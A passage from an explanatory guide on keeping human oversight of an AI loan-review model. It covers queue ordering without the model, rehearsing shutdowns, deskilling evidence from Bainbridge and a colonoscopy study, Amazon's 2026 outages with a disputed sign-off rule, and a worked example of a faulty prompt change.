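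Without the model, the lender can't rank cases by the model's confidence, so it needs its own rule for ordering the queue. It could start with the applicants who would suffer most from a delay, such as someone who needs a car repaired to keep a job. Applicants will soon learn to say their case is urgent, so staff should ask for a deadline and some evidence.

Managers may prefer to do the easy applications first. If an application from a salaried person with one bank account takes 25 minutes, ten reviewers can decide 144 of them a day instead of 90 cases. But gig workers would then wait longest because their paperwork is untidy, and the delay might be unlawful discrimination if a disproportionate share of them belong to a protected group. The lender could limit this by reserving a third of each day's reviews for the oldest applications. Before opening any file, staff should check that the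 applicant still wants the loan.

### Rehearsals

A fallback plan contains several guesses, including the 40 minutes a reviewer needs to decide an application without the model. If it takes 55 minutes, ten reviewers can decide only 65 applications a day. The lender can test the estimate by having five reviewers work without the model for half a day. They would complete about 22 applications instead of the 75 they would review with the model, leaving about 53 to catch up on.

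The lender should also practise the stop, preferably at an awkward time such as Friday evening, when the June order arrived. It should check how long the person on duty took to find the instructions, whether the switch worked, and whether any approvals went out afterwards. A meeting to talk through the procedure costs less, but it won't uncover practical problems such as a reserve underwriter's expired password. The Financial Stability Board also suggests joint exercises with AI suppliers. A small lender will probably have to join one through its trade association.

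### Losing the skill to work without the model

The reserve plan assumes that reviewers can still decide a loan by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automation tends to undermine that assumption. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which often includes the hardest cases. People also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which may take more skill than the ordinary work did. But automation has removed the ordinary work they used to practise on, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for some time may no longer have the skill to run it by hand.

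Bainbridge also pointed out that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. A loan reviewer who joins the lender today enters a team that sees 300 difficult or declined applications a day and none of the 700 ordinary approvals, so she may never learn what an ordinary application looks like. Bainbridge's argument came from industrial process control and aircraft cockpits, and her paper was an analysis rather than an experiment.

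A medical study later reported what may be the same effect. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors then used the AI for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

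Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent when they worked without it afterwards. This fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed in ways the study didn't measure. The centres also became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, lower than their unaided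 rate before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it may mean that something other than lost skill had reduced detection.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and searched less carefully on days without it. The remedy depends on the explanation, because a doctor can change a habit more quickly than she can relearn a skill. In either case, though, doctors at a hospital whose software has just failed might miss more adenomas than they did before they had it.

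Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. The lender could have each reviewer decide one randomly chosen application a day without the model, then compare her decision with the model's recommendation. This takes 28 minutes longer than an ordinary review. For ten reviewers, the extra time costs $350 a day, or about $87,500 a year, and would be enough for 23 ordinary reviews a day. One unaided application per reviewer each week would cost $17,500 a year. There is no good evidence on how much practice loan reviewers need, so the lender should have a senior underwriter check a sample of the unaided decisions to see whether accuracy falls over the year.

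New reviewers need more practice without the model. If they spend their first four weeks deciding loans by hand, each will complete about 180 applications, at a cost of $9,000 in wages. Only part of that is an extra cost, because those applications need decisions anyway.

Some organisations don't need to keep the skill as a fallback. If a lender could close for three weeks without doing much harm, closing might cost less than years of practice. A hospital can't delay its patients' care that long. But the lender's reviewers also need the skill for their everyday work, because someone who can no longer assess an applicant's income will find it hard to notice when the model has assessed it wrongly.

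### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off

After a failure, managers often add another approval. In early March 2026, some customers couldn't see prices, check out or open their accounts on Amazon's website and shopping app. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector. Amazon blamed a software deployment. The *Financial Times* then obtained an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning they affected many systems or customers. The briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

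According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which drew on that report, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied having such a requirement and said that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code (Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*).

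The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A manager could have proposed a rule that never took effect. An incident can also involve AI without any AI-written code, for example if an engineer follows an AI assistant's bad advice and writes the change herself. But the reported rule and the denial can't both accurately describe what Amazon's engineers had to do, and it's unclear from the public evidence which is right.

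Whether or not Amazon adopted it, such a rule would prevent a failure only if the senior engineer had time to check the change and could spot the fault. If 50 engineers each made four AI-assisted changes a day and each check took 15 minutes, the checks would take 50 hours of senior engineers' time every day. Senior engineers who hurried their approvals would have the same problem as the reviewer with 3.6 minutes per case.

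The lender can ask the same question about its own failures. Prompt 17, the change that made the income comparison miss applicants' second jobs, is a useful example because several things went wrong at once.

| What went wrong | Would another sign-off have helped? | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The new prompt ignored wages in a second account | Perhaps, if the signer knew how gig workers are paid | Give the signer both prompts' results on real files |
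| No test application had wages in two accounts | Only if the signer checked the test set | Add such applications to the test set |
| The new prompt applied to every applicant from the first day | No, unless the signer could limit the release | Start with one application in 20 and run the old prompt beside it |
| The error lasted seven weeks | No | Compare the incomes found each week with those found before the change |
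| The screen put the second payslip in a list of other documents | No, because the screen was already in use | Show every payslip beside the stated income |

If the lender had released the new prompt to one application in 20, 250 applications would have gone through both prompts in the first week. An engineer could have sorted them by the difference between the two income figures and read the ten with the largest differences. The second job would probably have been among them, and the lender would have had a few dozen refusals to correct instead of about 7,000 to search.

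Before making a sign-off permanent, the lender can test it with known errors, as it tests its loan reviewers. It could mix 10 old changes that caused trouble with 40 that didn't, remove the dates and comments, and ask senior engineers who don't remember them which they would approve. If the engineers reject most of the harmful changes and few of the others, the sign-off is worth their time. If they approve prompt 17 again, the lender should have them improve the test set instead.
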